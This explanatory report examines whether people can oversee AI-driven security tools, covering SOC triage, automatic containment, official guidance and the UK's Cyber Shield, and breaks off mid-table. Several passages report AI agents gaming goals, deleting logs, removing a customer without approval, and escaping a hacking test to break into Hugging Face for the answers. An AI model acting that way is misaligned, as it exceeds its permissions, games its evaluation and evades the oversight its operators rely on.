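# Human oversight of AI-driven security systems: whether it can work, and what happens when it fails

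## What AI security systems do and what overseeing them means

An AI security system is security software in which a model trained on data, rather than a set of hand-written rules, detects attacks, chooses responses or carries them out. These systems range from the malware classifier in an antivirus product to agents, which use a language model to plan steps and tools to carry them out. Organisations buy them because the traces of an attack are scattered through more data than any team can read, and because an intruder can get far into a network before an analyst starts investigating.

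Overseeing such a system means that people can find out what it did, judge whether that was right, and stop or reverse it if not, and that someone has the authority to do so. This is hard because much of the software's value comes from acting before anyone has looked. Cutting an intruder off from a laptop also cuts off the laptop's owner, and doing the same on a server cuts off everyone who uses it.

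### How an organisation defends a network

Defence begins with sensors, such as endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each computer, records what programs do there, raises alerts, and can cut the machine off from the network. Other sensors watch network traffic, email and sign-ins. The sensors send their records to a central store, the SIEM (security information and event management), which compares records from different places and raises its own alerts. Users also report problems. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), written for the security training body SANS Institute, reports that 86% of survey respondents said endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, compared with 78% for automated SIEM alerts and 77% for problems that users report.

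Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors them and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do triage, deciding which alerts are real and which need action first. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that Tier 1 passes up, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders who haven't triggered an alert. Once the team believes an attack is real, it moves to containment, which means any action that stops the attack spreading, such as isolating a machine or locking an account. During recovery, which comes next, staff remove the intruder's tools, reset passwords, and rebuild and reconnect machines.

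Triage eats much of the working day, for a reason that is mostly arithmetic. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts, one in 10,000, had a link to a true attack. Suppose a model labels such alerts and is right 99% of the time, on attacks and harmless events alike. The chance that an alert it labels an attack really is one comes to

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.01

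so about a hundred false positives, harmless events that the system treats as attacks, accompany each real one. A somewhat better detector changes this less than one would hope. Combining several independent signs before concluding anything changes it a good deal more, and the products that act on their own rely on doing so. Analysts who face the raw stream cope in other ways. They suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity score, Ndichu and colleagues report, and a careful attacker can hide in what they skip.

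### One alert, from detection to isolation

When someone logs on to a laptop in an accounts department, Windows keeps credential material in the memory of a process named LSASS. This includes password hashes, scrambled forms of passwords that Windows will in many cases accept in place of the password. An intruder with administrator rights on the laptop can copy this memory and use the contents to log in to other machines, as MITRE explains in *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), an entry in its public catalogue of attack techniques. The technique is old but still in use. The NotPetya malware carried a tool for it, and MITRE also lists an attempt during the 2025 data-wiping attacks on Poland.

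The EDR sensor records an unfamiliar program opening LSASS with full access and writing a copy of LSASS's memory to disk. The case then passes through six points where a person or a machine may make a decision.

1. The sensor blocks the copying or only records it. No analyst can take part in a decision this quick, but an administrator may have shaped it months before. MITRE lists Windows settings that prevent such access or shield the credentials, and notes that one of the main ones, Credential Guard, is off by default.
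2. An analyst or a model judges whether the alert is real. Legitimate software touches LSASS too, and an attacker can do the copying with a signed component of Windows. According to *The Detection Gap*, a Symantec guide for analysts, the giveaway is which process asks for the memory, and how. A Tier 1 analyst would look at that and perhaps ring the IT department. A model would look for other suspicious signals from the same laptop or account.
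3. Someone, or the software, picks what to contain. Isolating the laptop breaks the intruder's connection, but hashes that have already left it may still work from another machine. Disabling the account deals with that and locks the employee out of everything. Microsoft, whose Defender products can do both, also offers a milder action that blocks the account on protected machines without disabling it.
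4. The action goes ahead at once or waits for approval. This is a setting. Microsoft lets customers choose, for each group of devices, whether ordinary repairs happen automatically or only after approval. Its "automatic attack disruption", the feature that contains attacks in progress, needs no approval even at the intermediate "semi" level. To keep it off a group of devices altogether the customer must choose no automated response, which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of machines.
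5. The laptop comes back onto the network. An analyst can release it at any time, and an automatic isolation also has a time limit, so here too a machine may get there first.
6. Staff work out what else the intruder reached, and which passwords to reset. Microsoft leaves this investigation and repair to the customer's own team.

A timeline published by Microsoft in August 2026 shows how long the automatic route took in an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. The attack was a different one (a user opened a malicious file, which abused a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code), but the decision points are much the same. Two detection engines fired at 09:23:20. The software selected isolation of the machine at 09:25:02, started the procedure 14 seconds later, and finished at 09:25:28. The whole response took 128 seconds, of which 102 were spent correlating the alerts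 and choosing the action. Nobody in the SOC did anything in that time. However, the 128 seconds are counted from the first alert, and the user had opened the file some time between 08:30 and 09:22. Microsoft also sells the software and chose to publish this case, which was a success.

An isolated laptop loses its network connection except to the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. Only Windows users see a notice that their device has been isolated. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* also warns that machines behind certain web proxies may not recover from full isolation, and that isolating a server that hosts virtual machines cuts all of them off. Trend Micro, which sells a similar feature, recommends exempting critical machines from some response actions because those actions could obstruct key operations. But the exemption leaves the machines intruders most want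 without the protection of those actions.

### Five kinds of system

The actions a security system can take matter more for oversight than how intelligent it is. Systems fall into five kinds based on those actions, and organisations have adopted some kinds much more widely than others.

Detection classifiers only attach labels, such as marking a file as malware or a sign-in as unusual. Their errors can waste an analyst's time or let an attack through, but have no other effect unless a person or another program acts on the label. These classifiers are in ordinary use, though the surveys count them together with other AI tools. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools in some form. Only 36% had made the tools part of a defined workflow, so most of those using them had no agreed procedure for checking the results.

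Automatic response systems isolate machines, disable accounts and block network addresses, so a false positive stops somebody from working. These systems are also ordinary products, and Microsoft builds one, called attack disruption, into its Defender suite, including the version for small businesses. Microsoft says it keeps the feature's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, at 99% or better. If that is right, up to one containment in a hundred hits an innocent user or machine. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the feature misses.

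Survey answers suggest more caution than product settings do. *Chapter 3*, part of a survey by Darktrace, which sells defensive AI, reports that 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% require human approval, and 13% allow only recommendations. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, containment goes ahead without approval even for customers who picked the middle setting. Some of the 70% may well have automatic containment running and not think of it as AI.

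When given an alert, an investigating agent queries logs, looks up the program involved, and writes an account of what happened with a suggested next step. An agent with read-only access can influence the response only if an analyst believes its account, while one that can also isolate machines is an automatic responder too. Some SOCs already use such systems. *Hephaestus* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft's Guided Response, which sorts incidents, recommends actions and retrieves similar past cases. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agentic assistant that researchers built while working as analysts in a SOC, where they observed how their colleagues used it.

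*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models in their work. Most valued the models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis, citing shallow technical depth and a lack of knowledge about their organisations. They laid much of the blame on their own SOCs' lack of readiness, and less on the models. Their main worry had shifted from false alarms to attacks that a team might miss because the model had classified them as harmless. This fear is usually described as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. They were still willing to adopt the tools, and described competitive pressure that left them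 little choice. The sample is small, selected for experience with language models, and spread over sixteen months in which the models changed a lot, so it is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of what the newest systems can do.

Flaw finders and patch writers work on software rather than on a live network. They search code for vulnerabilities and may write the repair. A patch has no effect until a developer accepts it, but a bad one can then reach every machine that runs the program. Knowledge of an unrepaired flaw is also dangerous in itself. Li and colleagues name Google's Big Sleep, the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave vetted partners restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's offensive ability. Very large institutions run these programmes, and there is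 less evidence about more everyday use. Announcing a survey of 536 practitioners, the SANS Institute (2026) listed application security among the areas where teams now treat AI as part of daily operations, but it did not separate flaw finding from other application security work.

Autonomous penetration testers attack systems with the owner's permission to find the ways in before a criminal does. Of the five kinds of AI security system, they can do the most damage by design, because a successful test is a break-in. In the same SANS survey, 61% of practitioners reported using AI in red-team work (simulated attacks), up from 33% a year earlier. That figure covers everything from asking a chatbot to draft a script to handing over the whole test. The survey doesn't measure the share using autonomous testers, which could be anything up to 61%.

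Both SANS surveys should be read with some caution. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) reports that 78% of practitioners in the AI survey actively used AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from about half. But only 27% described their deployment as mature production, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45%. The survey's sponsors include Microsoft and the penetration-testing firm XBOW, and Bromiley, who wrote the full report, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026), lists a post at the security company Prophet Security. Classifiers and automatic containment are clearly routine by 2026, and language-model assistants are common for writing and summarising. Nobody seems to have measured well how many organisations let an agent investigate or attack without someone following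 along.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves. For example, the software proposes isolating a laptop in the accounts department and waits for someone to click "approve". A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when they learn of the action only afterwards, or never.

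People can hold different positions for different actions by the same product. In the QNET case, the SOC could release the machine at any time, so it was on the loop for the continuing isolation. It was out of the loop in practice for the decision to isolate, which took 102 seconds and involved no one. A stop button puts a person on the loop only if they are awake, looking at the screen and have enough time to intervene.

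A separate distinction, between automated and autonomous systems, concerns how a system arrives at an action. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes it from robotics. An automated system executes tasks defined in advance, like a factory arm repeating a weld, while an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers never programmed. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction but includes a significant degree of human control in its definition of automation. It seems better to treat human control separately, because combining it with automation obscures the case that most needs watching, where an adaptive system acts on its own. A fixed rule that deletes any file matching a known virus is automated, even though no human is in the loop. If an agent improvises during an investigation, it is autonomous even when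 its owner must approve every command.

Vendors can also overstate how autonomous their tools are. XBOW advertised its penetration tester as fully autonomous and needing no human input when it topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Mayoral-Vilches points out that XBOW's own security team reviewed the tool's 1,060 findings before submission, to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools. The system therefore scanned and attacked without approval, and people were involved only in submitting the reports. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a buyer who believes the word "autonomous" may stop supervising a tool that still needs it. The concern is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy with robots rather than on recorded cases. Mayoral-Vilches also concluded, in June 2025, that no system could yet do without human review of hard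 cases. A year later, Li and colleagues described frontier models as having crossed a capability threshold in offensive work, so the paper's ratings are now more dated than its definitions.

In a sense, a person can also decide without being present. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) uses "agency" to mean that someone configures a system to perform future tasks independently. The administrator who set the accounts department's laptops to "semi" did this, perhaps without knowing what the setting permits. That was a human decision, but the administrator made it long before the alert and for laptops in general.

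### The parts of oversight

The concern that people will be too slow to correct their machines predates AI security software. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). The article argues that people cannot always correct a machine just because they made it. A machine can escape correction by being faster than people, even if it is no more intelligent. People can criticise it in theory, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener gives the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react. He proposes that human understanding of a machine should develop in step with its performance, though this is hard to achieve.

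In a second passage of the article, Wiener compares the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. The patient's muscles may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because he receives no information from them about his body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but lack the information needed to decide when to use it. An overseer needs both power and knowledge. For security systems, it helps to distinguish four requirements.

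Vendors most readily supply information about what the system did. When Microsoft Defender contains something, it marks the incident with a tag and a yellow banner, shows the affected accounts and machines, and logs the action.

The banner shows that the software isolated the accounts laptop because a program copied LSASS memory. To judge whether that was right, the analyst may also need to know whether a technician was running a diagnostic tool that afternoon, and have the skill to tell that from an attack. Darktrace's respondents use the word "visibility" loosely, since 89% say they have good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, but 74% say they are limiting what AI may do in their SOC until its explanations improve.

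Being able to stop or undo an action depends on its reversibility, meaning whether and how fast it can be taken back. Microsoft says that staff can undo every automatic action in attack disruption. Undoing a laptop's isolation restores its connection but not the afternoon's lost work, and some other actions, such as publishing a flaw, can't be undone. Actions can also be reversed by accident. Microsoft warns customers that a script that routinely re-enables current employees' accounts may restore one that attack disruption has just disabled, in the middle of an attack. Because some actions can be undone, Wiener's warning about late criticism needs qualifying for security work. It applies most strongly to actions that are both fast and permanent. When staff object late to the isolation of a laptop, the loss is a few hours.

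The last and least technical part of oversight is authority. Microsoft's software requires an analyst to have the right role to isolate or release a machine by hand. But even with that role, a junior analyst working at three in the morning may not be allowed under the organisation's rules to reconnect a payment server that the system has flagged.

### Who depends on the system

The people with a stake in these systems hold very different shares of those four parts. The SOC has the console, the logs and usually the release button, but it may not belong to the organisation it protects. Ten of the 25 practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed worked for managed SOCs, which sell monitoring as a service. In that arrangement, the people best placed to judge an action don't work for the company that bears its consequences.

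The organisation that bought the system has authority over it, at least formally, because its managers choose the product, the settings and the exemptions, but they often lack visibility. When Crowley asked 69 senior security executives for the single biggest barrier to using their SOC fully, 24% named a lack of visibility across the enterprise, the most common answer. The software's maker also keeps some control that its customers cannot fully see. Microsoft, for example, trains the detectors, sets the precision they must reach and has its own experts review what they do.

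The system can also cut off access for staff, customers and members of the public. The owner of the accounts laptop gets a notice that the network is gone and can ring the help desk. A customer whose order fails because the software has isolated a server gets an error page that does not mention a security system, and has no way of knowing there is a decision to contest.

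## The case for human approval before consequential actions

The most cautious way to run an AI security system is to let it investigate and recommend, but require human approval before it does anything that could cause serious harm. A person reads the proposal, perhaps rings somebody, and approves or refuses. Most of the security professionals in Darktrace's survey said they require this, and the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) recommend it for the riskier actions. Almost everyone who holds this view wants approval only for consequential actions, which are those that would do a lot of damage if they were wrong or would be hard to undo.

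### Why an action should wait

Defenders can cause outages themselves. This is the starting point of *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. The post opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try another, but defenders work on systems that the business is using at that moment. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Chismon adds that a botched defence that takes down the company's IT would look to some board members much like an attack, except that they "can't shout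 at an attacker over the phone".

Chismon also points out that defensive work often has no clear sign of success. Automated tools do well when the result shows whether they were right, as when an attacker's malware "calls home". Isolating the accounts laptop gives no such signal, because the suspicious connections stop whether they came from an intruder or from a technician running a diagnostic tool. The software can therefore repeat the same mistake many times with no sign of it in its own data.

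The next premise, that people know the context, is probably the weakest part of the argument. An approver may know that the laptop belongs to the only employee who can run the payroll due at five o'clock, even though no log records it. The SOC practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed complained that language models had too little information about their organisations. But approvers can lack context too. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, a consultant's commentary on the NCSC post, mentions firewall changes that stall because nobody is certain what they might break. Organisations can also write down much of the context, such as which server runs the payroll, for software to read. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, lists interpreting alerts in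 light of an organisation's own systems among the jobs AI may help with. People keep an advantage in what nobody has recorded, such as what the technician is doing this afternoon.

Agents are also unpredictable. The fullest official account of this is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with its Five Eyes counterparts. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, because updates cause reboots. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means technically achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The same prompt can also produce different actions on different occasions. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

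Those examples are invented, but two notices describe real ones. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to press reports of an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the removal. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an incident involving OpenAI models that were taking a test of their hacking ability. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the test's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

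Neither case involved a defensive product, but both show that an agent with a legitimate goal can take a step nobody thought to forbid. Human approval has an advantage over a list of banned actions here, because the approver can refuse something the list's author never imagined. However, the OpenAI case also complicates the argument for approval, since an agent that can break out of a test environment might also get round an approval prompt. Approval therefore needs technical limits behind it. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 pairs oversight with sandboxing and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

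Unpredictability is a weaker reason to restrict older kinds of automation. Microsoft's attack disruption can isolate the wrong laptop, but it can only take actions from a short list. The Five Eyes guidance is mainly about agents built on language models, so some of it probably doesn't apply to containment features that have been in ordinary products for years.

Finally, someone must be accountable for the action. Chismon concludes that a person must consider every defensive action and take responsibility for it, because mistakes can do so much damage and it is so hard to tell whether an action worked. The Five Eyes guidance describes how accountability can be lost when several agents each handle part of a task. If the outcome is wrong, the scattered logs don't show which agent caused the error. A named approver at least gives the organisation a person to question first.

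A person can be accountable for an action without having approved it, just as an administrator who switched on automatic containment could answer for every isolation that follows. An argument for human approval based on accountability must therefore also claim that it is unfair or pointless to hold people responsible for something they had no chance to prevent. People who would rather set a system's limits in advance reject that claim. Whether the law requires approval is a separate question.

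A rough comparison of costs shows how the premises fit together. Suppose the system's proposed action is mistaken with probability p, and a mistaken action does harm H. An approver catches a share c of the mistakes. Waiting for the approver costs D whenever the attack is real, because the intruder keeps working. Leaving aside the approver's wages and the cases where the approver wrongly refuses, approval is worthwhile when

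p × c × H > (1 − p) × D

If p is 0.01, based on Microsoft's precision figure for automatic containment, and the approver is perfect (c = 1), approval is worthwhile only if a mistaken action does more than 99 times as much harm as the delay. An employee's lost afternoon may well fall below that threshold, but a payment server outage or the permanent deletion of records could exceed it. For a new agent, p is poorly known and may be far higher than 0.01, which strengthens the case for approval.

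### What the official guidance reserves for people

The Five Eyes agencies published their guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers all kinds of agents, from procurement assistants to patching tools, and its general rule is that organisations should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This rule is hard to follow in security work, because an agent that investigates intrusions has to read sensitive logs.

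The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, where a mistake would do serious harm. Their examples are system resets, deletion of critical records, and network egress (sending data out of the network). Read literally, the egress requirement would make an investigating agent ask permission before checking a suspicious file against an outside database. Requests to delete logs or audit records must be quarantined until a person reviews them, a rule that would have stopped the insider in the agencies' own scenario. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval, because an agent could otherwise rate its own deletion of the logs as routine.

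The agencies also accept a middle tier, in which several agents can approve moderate-stakes actions without human involvement. High-stakes actions require approval from both the agents and a human.

The Australian Signals Directorate's own guidance, which is specific to cyber defence, allows AI more autonomy. The Directorate asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" and limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It says AI may sort alerts and carry out several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, provided that people oversee the high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI proposes containment and a human responder reviews the proposal. During recovery, AI may start automated repairs, but a person must approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as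 restoring a system or rolling back data.

The two rules in the oversight section conflict over isolating a laptop, the most common action. Isolation changes the laptop's state, which would require approval, but it is also narrow and reversible, and an organisation can approve it in advance. The second rule is most sensibly read as an exception to the first. On that reading, the table shows how both documents would treat some typical actions, though neither mentions laptops specifically.

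| Action | Five Eyes guidance | Australian Signals Directorate |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts and summarising incidents | Automatic if the task is low-risk and non-sensitive | Automatic, but staff check the output before acting on it |
| Isolating one laptop on strong evidence | Depends on how the organisation rates the action's impact, likelihood and reversibility | Automatic if preapproved |
| Containment on unclear evidence | The agent stops and refers the case to a person | The system proposes and a person reviews |
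| Resetting or restoring a system | A person approves | A person approves |
| Deleting logs | The request waits for a person | Not listed, but irreversible, so a person approves |

The payment server is harder to classify. Isolating it is technically reversible, and an organisation could approve it in advance, but an hour offline might cost more than many intrusions. Neither document defines how much damage counts as high impact, so each organisation has to decide for itself, preferably before an incident.

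### Who else holds the view

In SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Steve Durbin, chief executive of the Information Security Forum, describes a fully autonomous system as a loop that takes in its own outputs, so an error in the original data carries through every later decision. Few organisations can vouch for their data from start to finish, and without a person in the loop the system becomes a single point of failure. Durbin therefore wants human approval as the default for any AI that can act on an organisation's systems or data. But Durbin also accepts that automated containment can be valuable in the first few seconds of an attack, when people can at best supervise the software rather than approve each action beforehand, with a hand-off to people as soon as the software's confidence drops or the stakes get too high.

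The Forum is a membership body for large companies that develops methods and "solutions" for managing security risk, so it stands to gain when companies decide they need more governance. Heaton's firm sells advice to businesses without a security team, and the article ends by inviting readers to get in touch. Vendors who sell autonomy have the opposite interest, and the claims of both sides deserve the same skepticism.

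The NCSC is building an autonomous defence of its own. Martin reports that the programme, Cyber Shield, is meant to use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. That gives the agency a reason to play down the difficulties, yet Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem.

### Slow approvals and tired approvers

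Supporters of approval have to answer two objections, the first of which is delay. In the QNET attack, 26 seconds passed between the software selecting isolation and the procedure ending. An approval step would have added the time needed to find someone, which could be most of an hour at three in the morning. The second objection is that approvers stop checking. Someone who has clicked "approve" two hundred times without incident may not read the next request properly, in which case the organisation has accepted the delay for little benefit. The Australian Signals Directorate lists overreliance and "oversight fatigue" as risks, and its questions for vendors include how a product prevents automation bias. But its main remedies are verification and continuous monitoring, which also depend on people staying attentive.

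The usual reply is to tier actions by risk, so that people see only the requests that need them. The NCSC post offers five criteria, which Martin lists as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one ordinary laptop is low risk on nearly all of them and can go ahead without approval. A firewall change for the whole company is high risk on reach, and probably on predictability too. Tiering shortens the approval queue, which reduces both fatigue and delay. It helps least when an action is both critical and urgent, for instance when ransomware seems to have reached the payment server, because it sends the decision to a person in the case where delay does the most harm.

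Supporters also advise starting with low-risk uses. Chismon suggests having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. According to Heaton, the NCSC considers a first use safe if the tool advises a person, works on a bounded set of systems, and does nothing that would be hard to undo. The Five Eyes agencies would then widen an agent's freedom in stages, and narrow it again after failures. This is good advice, but trust has to build up separately for each kind of action, because a year of accurate summaries is weak evidence that an agent should be allowed to isolate servers. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table with one row per security workflow that records how much autonomy the AI has, who is accountable for it, and when the permission expires. Without an expiry date, a permission granted for one model on one network tends to remain in force after both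 have been replaced.

The last reply is to accept the delay. The Five Eyes agencies say organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards and evaluation methods mature. That describes the trade-off fairly for most agents. If an agent processes invoices a day late, its owner loses some efficiency. In security, delay also gives the intruder time, so caution about the agent can increase the risk from the attacker. Resilience reduces that risk. A company that has tested its backups and can run for an hour without the payment server will survive a slow approval or a mistaken isolation. Durbin recommends exercises in which the AI tools are wrong, slow or compromised, so that staff learn beforehand whether they can cope. These preparations take money and practice, and a small firm with one analyst may have little of either.

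An approval system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. The Five Eyes agencies want agents to stop and escalate in uncertain cases, which they call failing safe. This isn't obviously safe for a security system, since stopping leaves the intruder connected. Durbin's allowance for the first few seconds suggests a different default, in which the software isolates the laptop at once without approval, then asks a person to decide whether it stays off the network.

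## The case for defences that act alone, and the case against racing on speed

A system that isolates a laptop and asks for approval afterwards already gives up a little human oversight for speed. Some people would give up much more. They argue that even a correct decision is worthless if it comes after the intruder has reached the payment server, so requiring approval for every action leaves fast attacks unopposed.

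Others accept that attacks are fast but doubt that faster AI is the remedy. They would limit what an intruder can steal and how many machines it can reach, so that the attacker's speed matters less. Like those who favour faster AI, they want some defensive actions to happen without human approval.

### Cyber Shield

The most ambitious official plan for autonomous defence is the UK's Cyber Shield. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, outlined the idea in April 2026. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said it should be operating within five years. The NCSC published the design on 7 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC argues that AI has cut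 some of an attacker's work, such as scouting a target and finding flaws, from weeks to minutes, and that attackers will soon be able to run whole intrusions without people. Asokan (2026), in *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*, notes that the agency had not yet detected a fully autonomous attack.

The plan pairs red agents, which probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses as human testers do, with blue agents, which defend the same systems by containing intruders and repairing what the red agents find. A red agent might discover that a password stored on the accounts laptop opens the payment server, and a blue agent might then change the password. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents wouldn't necessarily need human intervention but would stay within parameters set by the systems' owners, government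 bodies or regulators. Agents in different organisations would also warn each other. At national level, automated workflows would scan important networks for exposed flaws and block domains known to be malicious.

These functions are at very different stages. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, that fully autonomous repair does not, and that the July plan had no timeline. According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, agents are intended to identify threats first and move towards automated remediation only later. The NCSC's annual review for the year to August 2026 still defines the programme broadly, as covering "agentic detection, analysis and response" (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026).

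National blocking is technically the simplest part and may be the hardest to oversee. A mistaken block on a domain is easy to reverse, but until somebody reverses it, it cuts off everyone in the country who uses that domain. By the NCSC's criteria for judging automation, such a block does well on reversibility but badly on reach. The limits could also conflict. A hospital may tell its blue agent never to disconnect a server that runs patient monitors, while a regulator wants every infected machine off the network within minutes. Somebody has to decide beforehand whose limit prevails, because the agents will act before people can confer.

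### Authority that a system earns

Cyber Shield's designers still have to decide when an agent is good enough to act. *On Earned Autonomy* (Morley, 2026) proposes one way to decide. Morley observes that automated defences today get their authority either from people who approve a type of response in advance or from customers who trust the vendor's accuracy figures, which come from the vendor's tests and not from the customer's network. Morley accepts that both methods work for known threats, and that even human approval is usually quick enough there. Both fall short against attacks through zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, because nobody has yet written a patch, a detection signature or a response plan for them.

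Morley would have the system build up a record on the network it is going to defend:

1. It trains on simulated traffic and attacks, which earns it no authority.
2. It connects to the live network and learns what normal traffic looks like there.
3. In "shadow mode", it records what it would have blocked, and why, without blocking anything. People review enough of these decisions to judge whether it would have been right.
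4. If it meets a threshold fixed beforehand, a separate program starts to carry out its blocks, but only for the class of attack on which it has proved itself. The recording continues, and the authority lapses automatically if performance drops.

Morley's company, NullRabbit Labs, makes both the judging program (IBSR) and the blocking program (Guard), so the paper also argues for the company's own technology. It relies on an invented example instead of trial results. The example replays Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let anyone send a web server a tiny "heartbeat" request and receive up to 64 kilobytes of its memory in return, sometimes with passwords in it. In the example, IBSR has no record of replies so much larger than the requests, and it classifies them as abuse with 91.3% confidence. That is above the operator's 90% threshold, so Guard blocks the requests, weeks before the public learns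 of the flaw.

The figures in this story weaken its case somewhat. During shadow mode, IBSR had flagged 23 oddities in encrypted traffic, of which 19 were malicious. That success rate of 83% is below the 90% bar, which IBSR clears only on its confidence in its own judgment of this one case. The 19 malicious cases were also attacks of other kinds. Morley warns elsewhere in the paper against extending a system's authority by extrapolation, but some extrapolation is unavoidable here, because no system can have a record against an attack that has never happened. Earned autonomy should work best for common attacks that produce plenty of evidence, such as mass password guessing, but existing playbooks already handle most of those.

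A system with a good record can still cause a lot of disruption. Morley imagines one with a false positive rate of 0.02% over 847,000 events in 30 days. If nearly all those events were harmless, it would have wrongly blocked about 170 of them, or between five and six a day. In shadow mode, reviewers can count such mistakes if they recognise them, but they can't see how much disruption the blocks would have caused, because no connection was cut and work such as payroll went on as usual.

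Morley acknowledges that an attacker could exploit the learning itself. An intruder who is already inside during the second step becomes part of "normal", and one who arrives later can shift the baseline a little each week. An attacker might also provoke the system into blocking legitimate traffic. People are better than the software at investigating why normal has changed, so Morley would move them from approving blocks to reviewing the baseline. Morley's boldest claim is that keeping the approval step is negligent once the record shows that a machine would have stopped attacks that slow approval let through. That follows only if the record also includes the harm from wrong blocks, which shadow mode measures worst.

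### What full automation has achieved

The best evidence on security software working with no human help comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition to build systems that find and patch flaws in open-source programs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the August 2025 final using the competitors' code and the organisers' data. Several of these researchers worked on finalist systems or for the organisers, so they know the subject well but are not independent. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 tasks drawn from real software, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted flaws in most of the tasks. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit, and no team could intervene in its system once the final had begun.

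Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore patched 68% of all the planted flaws, or 80% of those they found. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

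DARPA put the average cost at about $152 a task. The results slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* show that this is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws, planted and real, that DARPA originally credited them with patching. That is still cheap for a serious vulnerability, and much of the cost came from several teams working on the same flaws.

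The individual results show how much can go wrong when nobody is allowed to intervene. The table covers the five teams for which Zhang and colleagues report what share of submitted patches were correct.

| Team | Final score | Correct patches | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 83.8% | Failed on every task from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79.2% | Showed no activity after the third of seven phases |
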